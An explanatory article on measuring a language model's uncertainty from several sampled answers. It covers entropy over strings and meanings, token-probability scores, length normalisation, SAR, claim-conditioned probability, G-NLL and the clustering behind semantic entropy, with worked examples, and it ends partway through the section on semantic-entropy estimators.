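# Measuring a language model's uncertainty from its sampled answers: semantic entropy and answer-consistency measures

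## What it means for a language model to be uncertain about an answer

Uncertainty estimation assigns a language model's answer a number that rises with the chance that the answer is wrong. One family of methods computes this number by sampling several answers to the same question from the same model and measuring how much they disagree. A model that names the same city in all ten answers is usually more likely to be right than one that names six different cities. The best-known method of this kind is semantic entropy, which scores how widely the answers differ in meaning. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024), Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues used it to flag wrong answers from six open models and GPT-4. The method requires no answer key or labelled examples.

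"Uncertain" is a technical word here. It describes a probability distribution over answers and makes no claim about doubt as a person feels it.

### Why one question gets different answers

A language model writes text one token at a time. A token is often a three- or four-character piece of a word, though very common words usually have their own token. At each step, the model takes the question and everything written so far and computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A decoding rule then picks one token and adds it to the text, and the process repeats. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, while random decoding draws one at random according to the computed probabilities. The probability of the whole answer, called the sequence probability, is the product of the probabilities of its tokens.

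A setting called temperature controls how often the software draws less likely tokens. Before drawing, the software raises each probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results so that they sum to one. For example, if three candidate tokens have probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 at temperature 1, they have roughly 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02 at temperature 0.5, and roughly 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19 at temperature 2. As the temperature approaches zero, random decoding turns into greedy decoding. Herbold and Lemmerich (2026), in *A Formal Framework for Uncertainty Analysis of Text Generation*, point out that changing the temperature in effect means using a different language model. An uncertainty score therefore applies to a model at a particular temperature, and the same model can give consistent answers at 0.2 and widely varying ones at 1.5.

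A model asked for the capital of Scotland may answer "The capital of Scotland is Edinburgh" on one random draw, "It is Edinburgh" on the next, and occasionally "Glasgow". Answers can also vary with the wording of the question, since one user types a full sentence and another types "capital scotland". Most of the scores in this field hold the question fixed and vary only the random draw.

Greedy decoding should return identical text every time, but it often doesn't. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) describes a test in which engineers asked a Qwen model about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 distinct replies. All 1,000 agreed for the first 102 tokens, then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". The replies differed because server load varied. A busy server processes requests in larger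 batches, which changes the order in which the chip adds numbers, and therefore the rounding. A tiny rounding difference can swap the ranking of the two most likely tokens. With software that fixed the order of addition, all 1,000 replies matched. Because this variation comes from server load, it is no substitute for deliberate random sampling.

### Entropy, and the trouble with free-form answers

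Entropy is the standard measure of how spread out a distribution is. If $p(y)$ is the probability of answer $y$, then

$$H = -\sum_y p(y)\,\ln p(y).$$

If a model answers "Edinburgh" with probability 0.9 and "Glasgow" with probability 0.1, the two terms in the entropy sum are 0.095 and 0.230, so the entropy is about 0.33. An even split would give an entropy of 0.69, and four equally likely cities would give 1.39. A model that always gives the same answer has an entropy of zero.

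Entropy is easy to calculate for a multiple-choice question. If there are four options, the model assigns each a probability, and the sum has four terms. Free-form answers are harder, partly because there are so many possible ones. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{47}$ possible strings of just ten tokens. That is too many to sum over, so the entropy has to be estimated from a sample.

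The other problem, that many strings can share one meaning, is worse because a larger sample doesn't fix it. Suppose a model always answers that Paris is the capital of France, but divides its probability evenly among "Paris", "It's Paris", "Paris, France" and "The capital is Paris". The entropy over strings is 1.39, the same as if the model divided its probability evenly among four different cities. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, a blog post from OATML, the Oxford group behind the *Nature* paper of the same name, distinguishes between having many ways to phrase one answer and having many different answers. Only the second should count as uncertainty about the answer.

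### Spread, confidence, correctness and hallucination

People use "uncertainty" loosely for several quantities that can come apart.

A model's uncertainty about a question is the spread of its distribution over possible answers, while its confidence applies to one particular answer. *Query-Level Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (2025) illustrates the difference with the capital of France. Measuring uncertainty requires the whole distribution over Paris, Toulouse, Lyon and the other candidates, while confidence in Paris is just the probability of Paris. Two models can therefore be equally confident in their top answers but differ in uncertainty. Suppose both give their top answer a probability of 0.6. If the first model puts the remaining 0.4 on a single alternative, its entropy is 0.67. If the second spreads it over forty alternatives at 0.01 each, its entropy is 2.15.

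The probability that an answer is correct depends on the world as well as on the model. A model that has learned a popular myth may repeat it with probability 0.98, even though the myth is false. Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues (2026) note in *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* that spread has no ground truth of its own. Researchers therefore test an uncertainty score against something they can check, usually whether the answer was right. That test is sensible, but it makes it easy to forget that the score measures spread rather than correctness.

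Finally, "hallucination" refers to bad output, and its meaning varies between papers. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) audited 91 conference papers with the word in their titles and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. Of the 24 first authors they surveyed, 23 said researchers should keep hallucination separate from uncertainty, and four said their own work had done so.

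### Confabulations and consistent errors

Farquhar and colleagues focus on confabulations, which they define as claims that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that they depend on irrelevant details such as the random seed. Their example is the question "What is the target of Sotorasib?" Sotorasib is a cancer drug that acts on a mutant protein called KRAS G12C. Under identical instructions, a model sometimes answers G12C, which is right, and sometimes G12D, which is a different mutation, so asking again exposes the problem. In another of their cases, Llama 2 Chat 70B gave a new function for the protein STARD10 in nearly every sampled answer, from regulating cell division to breaking down lipids.

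A consistent error is a wrong answer that appears in nearly every sample. Farquhar and colleagues say it could come from training data that contains a common misconception, training that rewards a false statement, or a systematic failure of reasoning. Resampling does not reveal these errors, because the answers agree. Farquhar and colleagues state that their method does not cover these errors, and its usefulness depends largely on how common they are.

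Papers differ in what they mean by "confabulation". Kim and colleagues use it for an error that persists under every rephrasing, instruction and decoding setting they try, and use "semantic illusion" for an error that at least one of these changes corrects. By these definitions, the Sotorasib mistake is a semantic illusion because another draw gives the right answer, while a myth that the model confidently repeats under every rephrasing is a confabulation. This is nearly the reverse of the Oxford usage. The Oxford sense is more useful for a method that works by asking again, because it picks out the errors that asking again can reveal.

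### Missing knowledge and open questions

Answers can also vary when nothing is wrong with the model. Statisticians distinguish epistemic uncertainty, which comes from lack of knowledge and shrinks with more information, from aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from the question or the data and remains even with more information. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) uses the example of a fair coin, where more training would not help a model predict heads correctly more than half the time. For question answering, *Uncertainty as Feature Gaps* (2025) contrasts a model that spreads its probability over many candidates because it lacks the answer with one that has the answer but gives several valid replies because the question is ambiguous. For example, the right answer to "When did the war end?" depends on which war is meant.

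The spread of sampled answers mixes the two. *Uncertainty Quantification and Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, classes variation across sampling runs as mixed for this reason, and Farquhar and colleagues do not try to separate the parts. There is a formal way to do it, which Liang and colleagues set out:

$$H[y \mid x] = \mathbb{E}_{p(\theta)}\big[H[y \mid x, \theta]\big] + I[y; \theta \mid x].$$

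Here $x$ is the question, $y$ the answer and $\theta$ the model's parameters. The left side is the total uncertainty. The first term on the right is the average entropy within each plausible version of the model, and counts as aleatoric. The second term, the mutual information, measures how much those versions' predictions differ, and counts as epistemic. The formula needs a whole population of plausible models, which is impractical to obtain for a network with billions of parameters. With a single model, the second term is zero and all of the spread counts as aleatoric, including the part that comes from ignorance. The formula is therefore little help to someone who has only ten samples from one model.

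The distinction between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty is disputed. Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment for Large-language Model Agents*, imagine a learner that has ruled out every explanation of its data except two, which make opposite predictions. Its epistemic uncertainty is at its maximum if the term means disagreement among the remaining models, but close to zero if it means the number of models that remain. The boundary between the two kinds also depends on the information available, since adding a second measurement may cleanly separate two classes that overlap on the first. It seems safest to treat the distinction as a reminder to ask why the answers differ, and to be wary of any score presented as measuring only one kind of uncertainty.

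### Ranking answers and calibrating them

A useful uncertainty score should at least rank wrong answers above right ones. The usual measure of this is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one. Random scores give an AUROC of 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

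Suppose three right answers have uncertainty scores of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5, and two wrong answers have scores of 0.4 and 0.9. There are six ways to pair a wrong answer with a right one. The wrong answer has the higher score in five of them (the exception is 0.4 against 0.5), so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

Calibration is different from ranking right answers above wrong ones. A score is calibrated when its confidence levels match how often the answers are right, so that 70% of the answers given 70% confidence are right. Suppose a model gives ten answers, five right and five wrong, and a score assigns 99% confidence to each right answer and 95% to each wrong one. Its AUROC is 1, the maximum, because every right answer ranks above every wrong one, but it is poorly calibrated because none of the answers at 95% is correct. A score that assigns 50% to all ten answers is perfectly calibrated on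 this set, but its AUROC is 0.5, so it is useless for deciding which answers to trust.

An entropy of 0.69 is not a probability, so we can't judge its calibration until we convert it into one. The conversion requires a set of questions with known answers. Any conversion that preserves the order of the scores leaves the AUROC unchanged, so a good ranking with bad probabilities is easier to fix than a bad ranking.

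The tone of an answer is a poor uncertainty score by this measure. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) reports that 75.3% of wrong answers contained no hedge. Hedged answers were wrong more often than unhedged ones (64.0% versus 40.2%), but models hedged so rarely that the AUROC was only 0.56. The tone of a single reply therefore gives a reader little evidence about whether it is wrong, which is a large part of the reason for sampling several.

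### From samples to a decision

Most estimators in this family follow four steps. They first sample several answers at a temperature above zero. They then compare the answers by exact match, by a similarity measure or by a test of whether two answers mean the same thing, and combine the comparisons into one number. The last step is to set a threshold above which the system treats the answer as unreliable.

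Suppose ten sampled answers to the sotorasib question give G12C seven times and G12D three times. The vote share, the fraction of answers in the largest group, is 0.7, and the entropy over the two groups is 0.61. An operator with an entropy threshold of 0.5 would withhold the answer, even though the majority is right. A lower threshold blocks more errors but also withholds more correct answers, so the choice depends on how harmful a mistake would be.

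*A Survey of Uncertainty Estimation Methods on Large Language Models* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways of choosing the answer the user sees. Some researchers return the majority answer, and others generate one extra answer at low temperature. Farquhar and colleagues use the second method. They compute the entropy from ten answers sampled at temperature 1 and take a separate one, sampled at 0.1, as the model's best answer. The score then describes a distribution of answers, while the right-or-wrong label applies to a single answer generated separately.

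What an outsider can compute depends on what the provider returns.

| Access to the model | Scores it allows |
|---|---|
| Text of the answers only | Vote share, similarity among answers, and discrete semantic entropy, which counts the answers in each meaning group |
| Text and token probabilities | All of the above, plus sequence probability, entropy over strings, and semantic entropy weighted by probability |
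| Weights and internal activations | All of the above, plus classifiers that researchers train on the activations |

Models with downloadable weights offer everything in the table. Commercial models offer less consistent access. GPT-4 did not expose token probabilities when Farquhar and colleagues ran their experiments, so they devised the discrete version. OpenAI added the probabilities later, but reasoning models, which write out a long chain of working before they answer, have tended not to provide them. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user quotes the error message "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models" for much of the GPT-5 series. OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, a reference page for developers, states that support for such settings varies by model.

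Some providers also withhold the temperature control. In 2025, Microsoft listed temperature and token probabilities as unsupported for OpenAI's reasoning models on its Azure cloud service. According to OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide*, Anthropic's Claude 5 Sonnet ignores temperature and the related sampling controls. Users of these models can still ask a question ten times and compare the replies, but the provider chooses the amount of randomness, which makes scores from different models hard to compare.

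The simplest way for a system to use an uncertainty score is to abstain, replying "I do not know" when the score is above a threshold. It can also show the answer with a warning, pass the question to a person, or search for documents and try again. Liang and colleagues also list asking for clarification and reasoning for longer. The right response depends on why the answers differ. A search may well settle what Sotorasib targets, but if the question is "When did the war end?", the system would do better to ask which war.

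## Scores computed from token probabilities

When a provider returns token probabilities, a user can compute several uncertainty scores without comparing what the answers mean. These scores treat an answer as a string, so "Edinburgh" and "It's Edinburgh" count as different answers. They are simple to compute, and most newer methods try to correct some flaw in them.

### Sequence probability and token entropy

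For an answer $y$ made of $T$ tokens, the sequence probability is

$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

where $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before position $t$. Software usually adds logarithms instead of multiplying, because a product of many small numbers soon becomes too small to store accurately. The resulting score is the negative log-likelihood, $-\ln p(y \mid x)$, which is zero for a certain answer and grows as the answer becomes less probable. If the three tokens of "It is Edinburgh" have probabilities 0.5, 0.9 and 0.8, the sequence probability is 0.36 and the negative log-likelihood is 1.02.

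Token entropy is the entropy of the model's distribution over its whole vocabulary at one position. Unlike sequence probability, which depends only on the tokens in the answer, it also accounts for the tokens the model could have written instead. Mean token entropy is the average over all positions in the answer. Xia and colleagues note that computing it requires the full distribution at each step, not just the probability of the chosen token.

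The extra information in token entropy doesn't always help. Malinin and Gales (2020), in *Uncertainty Estimation in Autoregressive Structured Prediction*, compared it with the probability of the chosen tokens on machine translation and speech recognition. They replaced outputs with correct ones, starting with the most uncertain, and measured how fast overall quality rose, on a scale where 0 is no better than a random order and 100 is perfect. For English-to-German translation, the average negative log-probability of the chosen tokens scored 45.8 and mean token entropy scored 28.1. They attribute this to entropy reflecting the chance of an error at a position, while the chosen token's probability relates to whether that particular token is wrong. A translator often has several good words to choose from, which raises the entropy even when the chosen word is correct.

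Averaging may also hide high uncertainty about a single word. In preliminary experiments for *Fact-Checking the Output of Large Language Models via Token-Level Uncertainty Quantification* (2024), Fadeeva, Rubashevskii and colleagues found that the highest token entropy in a claim was noticeably more useful than the mean token entropy.

### Predictive entropy and rare strings

Predictive entropy is the entropy of the model's distribution over exact answer strings. There are too many strings to sum over, but entropy is also the average value of $-\ln p(y \mid x)$ when answers come from the model at random. A sample of $N$ answers therefore gives a Monte Carlo estimate, meaning one based on random draws:

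$$\hat H = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} -\ln p(y^{(n)} \mid x).$$

The formula needs no extra weights, because probable strings already turn up more often in the sample.

Malinin and Gales used ensembles, which are groups of models trained for the same task from different random starting points. They trained ten translation models and six speech recognition models, and combined each group's predictions before computing the entropy. Training ten copies of a large language model is usually too expensive, so *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) draws all its samples from a single model, and *MARS* (2024) does the same.

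Kuhn and colleagues point out that low-probability strings dominate the average because their logarithms are large in magnitude. Suppose a model gives one answer with probability 0.9 and spreads the remaining 0.1 evenly over 1,000 other strings. Each rare string has probability 0.0001 and adds a term of 9.21 to the average when it appears, while the common answer adds a term of 0.105. The true entropy is 1.02, and the rare strings account for about 91% of it.

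With ten samples, the estimate depends mostly on how many rare strings happen to appear:

| Rare strings among ten samples | Chance of this happening | Estimated entropy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35% | 0.11 |
| One | 39% | 1.02 |
| Two | 19% | 1.93 |

The estimator is right on average, but a single run could give 0.11 or 1.93 for the same question. That noise makes it harder to rank questions by uncertainty.

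This may partly explain why predictive entropy did so badly in a recent test in which people judged whether answers were correct. *A Tale of Two Error Categories* (Ilia and Aziz, 2026) compared seven scores on four fairly small models and three sets of 100 questions. Predictive entropy, estimated from ten samples, came last in nine of the twelve combinations of model and question set.

### Why length matters

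Sequence probability falls as an answer gets longer, even if every token is equally probable. At 0.9 per token:

| Answer length | Sequence probability | Negative log-likelihood | Average per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 tokens | 0.59 | 0.53 | 0.105 |
| 20 tokens | 0.12 | 2.11 | 0.105 |

By the total, the longer answer looks four times as uncertain. Length normalisation replaces the total with the average:

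$$-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ln p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

The exponential of this average is the perplexity, which *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (2025) lists as closely related to sequence probability. Both answers in the table have a perplexity of 1.11. For predictive entropy, researchers divide each sampled answer's negative log-likelihood by that answer's length before averaging across answers.

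Kuhn and colleagues interpret this as assuming that an answer's expected uncertainty does not depend on its length. The assumption is reasonable if longer answers use more words to say the same thing. It is less reasonable if a model tends to ramble when it doesn't know the answer, or if each extra sentence adds another claim that could be wrong.

Normalisation can also hide serious uncertainty about one important token. Suppose an answer contains a one-token name with probability 0.1, and all its other tokens have probability 0.99. In a five-token answer, the average negative log-probability is 0.47. In a twenty-token answer it is only 0.12, although the model is just as unsure of the name. The totals, 2.34 and 2.49, are much closer. However, the total is misleading when small uncertainties accumulate over many tokens.

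The theoretical case for normalisation is weak. Kuhn and colleagues say the practice has had empirical success but "little theoretical justification". Malinin and Gales borrow the idea of an entropy rate, the entropy per symbol of a sequence, from information theory. But a rate per token is a different quantity from the uncertainty of a whole answer. The normalised scores also aren't probabilities of answers, because they can add up to more than 1. For example, eight different twenty-token answers could each have a sequence probability of 0.12 and a normalised score of 0.9, and the normalised scores would add up to 7.2.

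The effect of normalisation varies with the task. In Malinin and Gales's tests, it raised the error-detection score from 30.7 to 46.6 for English-to-German translation and from 26.6 to 66.8 for speech recognition on recordings of meetings. Normalisation probably suits speech recognition partly because the usual measure of quality, word error rate, is also an average per word, whereas an answer to a trivia question is right or wrong as a whole. Kuhn and colleagues found that normalisation made a large difference on CoQA, a set of questions about supplied passages with both long and short answers, and none on TriviaQA, where the reference answers are a few words at most.

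Later question-answering studies disagree even on the direction of the effect. Duan, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Shifting Attention to Relevance*, report that normalisation lowered the average AUROC of predictive entropy from 0.675 to 0.644. Aichberger, Schweighofer and Hochreiter (2024), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Estimation in LLMs*, report that it raised the average from 0.677 to 0.689. However, it lowered the AUROC of a single answer's negative log-likelihood in all 18 settings they tried. For full-sentence answers from one 8-billion-parameter model, the drop was from 0.649 to 0.532, which is close to chance. They suggest that averaging dilutes the few improbable tokens that carry most of the useful information. (Length can also distort the tests themselves, if the correctness judge favours answers of a certain length.)

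### Giving more weight to the tokens that matter

Both the total and the average give every token equal weight. Duan and colleagues object that a few words usually carry most of an answer's meaning. Their example is the question "What is the ratio of the mass of an object to its volume?", to which a model replies "density of an object". Only "density" answers the question, but the model may assign the lowest probability to "of".

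Their method, SAR (shifting attention to relevance), measures a token's relevance by deleting it. A separate model compares the question and answer with and without the token and gives a similarity between 0 and 1. The relevance $R_t$ is one minus that similarity, so a token whose removal changes the meaning a lot gets a high relevance. The token-level score then weights each token's negative log-probability by its share of the total relevance:

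$$\text{TokenSAR}(y) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \frac{R_t}{\sum_k R_k}\,\big[-\ln p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\big].$$

The weights sum to one, so this is also a form of length normalisation. Here is how it works with invented numbers for two cases, one where the model is unsure of "of" and one where it is unsure of "density":

| Token | Weight | Negative log-probability, unsure of "of" | Negative log-probability, unsure of "density" |
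|---|---|---|---|
| density | 0.80 | 0.2 | 2.0 |
| of | 0.05 | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| an | 0.05 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| object | 0.10 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| **Plain average** | | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| **TokenSAR** | | 0.31 | 1.66 |

The plain average is the same in both cases, but TokenSAR is much higher when the uncertainty is in the word that answers the question. MARS also weights tokens by meaning, but according to Xia and colleagues, it takes the weights from a BERT model, a smaller language model.

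SAR has a second part that works on whole answers. For each sampled answer, it adds to the sequence probability a share of the probabilities of the other samples, in proportion to how similar they are:

$$-\ln\Big(p(y_j \mid x) + \frac{1}{\tau}\sum_{k \neq j} g(y_j, y_k)\,p(y_k \mid x)\Big).$$

Here $g$ is the similarity between two answers and $\tau$ controls how much weight the other answers get. The final score is the average over all samples. An improbable answer therefore gets a lower uncertainty if other samples resemble it.

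Most of the improvement came from this second part, which compares whole answers with one another. Duan and colleagues tested four chat models on trivia and science questions, with five samples per question. Plain predictive entropy had an average AUROC of 0.675, and token weighting raised it only to 0.678. The whole-answer part alone reached 0.727, and both together reached 0.724. Token weighting made little difference in this experiment, even though the objection to treating all tokens alike is sensible.

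Claim-conditioned probability, from Fadeeva and colleagues, instead uses the words the model could have written at each position. They distinguish three reasons why a model might spread its probability over several next words: uncertainty about which kind of claim to make next, such as a person's graduation year or field of study; uncertainty about which word to use for the same thing; and uncertainty about the fact itself. Only the third suggests an error, so the method tries to remove the other two.

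The calculation starts from a text that the model has already written. At each word, the software takes the most probable alternatives and substitutes them one at a time. A natural language inference (NLI) model, which labels a pair of texts as entailment, contradiction or neutral, then compares each altered text with the original. Entailment means that the alternative makes the same claim. Contradiction means that it makes a competing claim of the same kind, and the method discards neutral alternatives as changes of subject. The word's score is

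$$\text{CCP} = \frac{\text{probability of the words labelled entailment}}{\text{probability of the words labelled entailment or contradiction}}.$$

Suppose a model writes "He worked as a doctor" in a biography, having given "doctor" a probability of 0.40, "physician" 0.20, "lawyer" 0.15 and "senior" 0.25. "Physician" preserves the claim, "lawyer" contradicts it, and "senior" begins a different description, so it is left out. The score for "doctor" is the total probability of the words that preserve the claim, divided by the total for those that preserve or contradict it. This gives 0.60/0.75, or 0.80, twice the raw probability of "doctor". Function words such as "the" are assigned a score of 1. The uncertainty of a whole claim is one minus the product of its words' scores.

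Fadeeva and colleagues tested the method on biographies written by seven models in four languages, and it detected false claims better than the simpler token scores did. In one biography of Madonna, it flagged the false claim that she had won 20 Grammy awards, while plain sequence probability flagged a true claim.

The method needs only one generated text, but each word's score is conditional on all the text before it. If a model has wrongly written that someone studied at Yale, it may then assign a very high probability to the university being in New Haven. A new answer sampled from the start could name a different university.

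### The case for using only the most likely answer

Aichberger and colleagues argue that the probability of the most likely answer is as theoretically sound a measure of uncertainty as entropy. If they are right, a system can estimate uncertainty without sampling.

The argument starts from scoring rules, which penalise a probability forecast according to what happens. A scoring rule is proper if a forecaster minimises the expected penalty by reporting the true probabilities. Any proper rule yields a measure of a model's uncertainty, which is the expected penalty if the answers follow the model's own distribution.

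The usual choice is the logarithmic rule, where the penalty is $-\ln p(y)$ for whichever answer $y$ occurs. Its expected value is the predictive entropy. Aichberger and colleagues use the zero-one rule instead, where the penalty is 0 if the most likely answer $y^*$ occurs and 1 otherwise. The expected penalty is then

$$1 - p(y^* \mid x).$$

This measure ranks questions in the same order as $-\ln p(y^* \mid x)$, the negative log-likelihood of the most likely answer. Entropy follows from one choice of penalty among several, so there is no special reason to treat it as the correct measure.

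Entropy and the zero-one measure can disagree. The two models described earlier both give their top answer a probability of 0.6, so the zero-one measure is 0.4 for both, but their entropies are 0.67 and 2.15. If the user sees only the top answer and wants to know whether it is right, it is not obvious that the number of alternatives should matter. Similarly, Malinin and Gales found in 2020 that when they included competing outputs in their estimates, error detection stayed about the same or got worse, because the score was less specific to the output being tested.

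Finding the most likely string exactly would require searching an enormous space, so Aichberger and colleagues approximate it with greedy decoding and call the result G-NLL. Greedy decoding can miss the best string. Suppose the first token is "New" with probability 0.6 or "Boston" with probability 0.4, and "New" continues as "York" or "Haven" with equal probability. Greedy decoding picks "New" and produces a sequence with probability 0.30, although "Boston" has probability 0.40. This seems to matter little in practice, since a wider search that kept five candidates at each step did not significantly improve the results.

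They also prove that the maximum can take far fewer samples to estimate than the entropy. In the earlier example with 1,000 rare strings, their formulas show that 4 samples are enough to guarantee an estimate of the maximum within 0.1 with 95% probability, and about 15,300 are enough for the entropy. These are worst-case guarantees, so fewer samples would often be enough. The two numbers differ so much because the bound for the maximum depends on how much probability lies near the top answer, while the bound for the entropy grows with the square of the range of log-probabilities.

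The experiments covered trivia questions, search queries and elementary maths problems, with six models from the Llama 3.1 and Falcon Mamba families. Each model answered once in a short phrase and once in a full sentence. G-NLL used one greedy answer, and the competing scores used ten samples at a temperature tuned for each dataset. G-NLL had the highest average AUROC, at 0.721, against 0.707 for discrete semantic entropy and 0.677 for predictive entropy. It had the highest AUROC in 10 of the 12 settings with short answers but only 3 of the 6 with full sentences. With full sentences from the instruction-tuned 70-billion-parameter Llama, the largest chat model in the test, G-NLL had an AUROC of 0.562, against 0.600 for discrete semantic entropy.

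Paraphrases are a problem for this argument. In the earlier Paris example, with four equally likely phrasings of one answer, the most likely string has a negative log-likelihood of 1.39. If the model instead divides its probability evenly between two one-word answers to another question, "Glasgow" and "Dundee", the negative log-likelihood is 0.69. G-NLL therefore wrongly ranks the Paris question as the more uncertain of the two, even though all four phrasings give the same answer, and so does predictive entropy.

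The damage depends on whether the number of phrasings varies between questions. If every answer had four equally likely phrasings, each negative log-likelihood would rise by 1.39 and the ranking would stay the same. An instruction to answer in a short phrase also reduces this variation, which may be why G-NLL did so well on short answers. But paraphrasing can't explain all of the results, because G-NLL clearly beat discrete semantic entropy on full sentences from both Llama models without instruction tuning, where variation in wording should have put it at a disadvantage.

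The error also goes in only one direction, because a meaning is at least as probable as any single string that expresses it. If the top string has probability 0.9, the model puts at least 0.9 on that meaning, but if the top string has probability 0.25, the meaning's probability could be anywhere from 0.25 to 1.

Aichberger and colleagues acknowledge that G-NLL does not account for meaning. Applying the same zero-one argument to meanings gives an uncertainty score of one minus the probability of the most likely meaning. This score is 0 in the Paris example and 0.5 in the Glasgow and Dundee example, which is the right order. But the probability of a single greedy answer doesn't include the probability of its paraphrases. Estimating that takes several sampled answers and a way to decide which of them mean the same thing, and Aichberger and colleagues leave open whether it can be done with less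 computation.

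## Semantic entropy: grouping answers by meaning

Semantic entropy is the entropy of a model's distribution over the meanings of its answers. Software samples several answers, clusters them by meaning, adds up the probability in each cluster, and computes the entropy over clusters instead of strings. Kuhn and colleagues introduced the method in 2023, and Farquhar and colleagues changed the final calculation in 2024. Both versions depend on an equivalence judge, which decides whether two answers mean the same thing.

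### A distribution over meanings

Suppose every possible answer has exactly one meaning. The probability of a meaning $c$ is then the sum of the sequence probabilities of all the strings that express it:

$$p(c \mid x) = \sum_{y \in c} p(y \mid x).$$

Semantic entropy is the ordinary entropy formula applied to these sums:

$$SE(x) = -\sum_c p(c \mid x)\,\ln p(c \mid x).$$

With natural logarithms, as here, the unit is the nat.

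Kuhn and colleagues illustrate the definition with two cases of a model answering "What is the capital of France?"

| | First case | Second case |
|---|---|---|
| Probability 0.5 | Paris | Paris |
| Probability 0.4 | Rome | It's Paris |
| Probability 0.1 | London | London |
| **Entropy over strings** | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| **Semantic entropy** | 0.94 | 0.33 |

The entropy over strings is the same in both cases. Merging doesn't change the entropy in the first case, because all three answers differ in meaning. In the second case, "Paris" and "It's Paris" merge into one meaning with probability 0.9, so the semantic entropy falls to 0.33 nats.

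The part that disappears has an exact interpretation. Entropy over strings always splits into two terms:

$$H(\text{strings}) = H(\text{meanings}) + \sum_c p(c \mid x)\, H(\text{strings within } c).$$

The second term is the average uncertainty about wording once the meaning is fixed. In the second case, the predictive entropy of 0.943 is the sum of a semantic entropy of 0.325 and a wording term of 0.618. Because semantic entropy leaves out the wording term, it can never exceed predictive entropy, and the two are equal only when each meaning has a single wording.

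Merging answers with the same meaning corrects the ranking that G-NLL and predictive entropy got wrong. Four equally likely ways of saying "Paris" have a semantic entropy of 0 instead of 1.39, while an even split between "Glasgow" and "Dundee" stays at 0.69. Kuhn and colleagues also expect merging to reduce the influence of filler words, because it adds together the probabilities of answers that differ only in those words, but they did not test this.

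The definition assumes that "means the same as" is an equivalence relation. Every answer must mean the same as itself, the relation must hold in both directions, and it must be transitive, so that if A means the same as B and B means the same as C, then A means the same as C. Answers fall into separate groups in exactly one way only if all three conditions hold.

### The clustering algorithm

Kuhn and colleagues use bidirectional entailment to test whether two answers mean the same thing. Two answers match if each logically implies the other, given the question. The test includes the question because a short answer such as "Paris" isn't a statement on its own and implies nothing. As a reply to "What is the capital of France?", it implies "The capital of France is Paris". The test requires entailment in both directions because a specific answer usually implies a vaguer one. For example, "She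 was born in Leith, in Edinburgh" implies "She was born in Edinburgh", but the second doesn't imply the first.

The algorithm goes through the sampled answers one at a time:

1. The first answer starts the first cluster.
2. For each later answer, the software takes the first member of an existing cluster and puts the question in front of both answers.
3. An NLI model labels whether the first question-and-answer text entails the second, and then whether the second entails the first.
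4. If both labels are "entailment", the new answer joins that cluster. If not, the software tries the next cluster.
5. An answer that matches no cluster starts a new one.

Comparing each new answer with only one member of each cluster reduces the number of comparisons when answers agree. Ten answers need nine comparisons if they all agree and 45 if they all differ, and each comparison runs the NLI model twice. Most questions fall near the lower end of this range because their answers form few clusters. With ten answers per question from a 30-billion-parameter model, Kuhn and colleagues found an average of 1.89 clusters for TriviaQA questions the model got right and 3.89 for those it got wrong. On CoQA, where the model could read a supporting passage, the averages were 1.27 and 1.77. The NLI model is much smaller than the model that writes the answers, and one comparison takes less time than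 generating a single token.

### When matches are not transitive

Checking one member per cluster is safe only if the judge's decisions are transitive, and real judges sometimes accept pairs that are close but not equivalent. For example, a judge that allows small differences in detail might match the launch date "1 October 1998" with "October 1998", and "October 1998" with "1998", but not "1 October 1998" with "1998".

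The result now depends on the order of the answers. If "October 1998" comes first, as it does in two of the six possible orders, the other two answers both match it and join its cluster, so the entropy is 0. In the other four orders, the algorithm ends with two clusters and an entropy of 0.64.

Kuhn and colleagues acknowledge the problem but say it was not noticeable when they inspected their clusters, because most matches were clear-cut. That is plausible for short trivia answers but less so for dates, places and quantities, which can be given at many levels of detail.

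One remedy is to impose transitivity. *HEDGE* (2025), a method for questions about images, compares the answers in pairs and then merges all those connected by a chain of matches. The clusters no longer depend on the order in which answers are compared, but one mistaken match can join two large clusters. If five answers give 1998 and five give 1989, a single false match between the two groups lowers the entropy from 0.69 to 0. *HEDGE* also uses contradiction labels to block some of these merges.

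### Turning clusters into a score

No one can list every string that expresses a meaning, so the true cluster probabilities are unknown. They have to be estimated from the sampled answers and, if the provider returns them, the answers' sequence probabilities. The published estimators share a name, but they differ more than one might expect in how they use this information.

The 2023 paper adds up the probabilities of the sampled strings in each cluster and then averages the negative logarithms over clusters:

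$$SE(x) \approx -\frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{i=1}^{|C|} \ln p(C_i \mid x),$$

where $|C|$ is the number of clusters. For two clusters with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, the terms are 0.105 and 2.303, and their average is 1.20 nats. The true entropy is 0.33.

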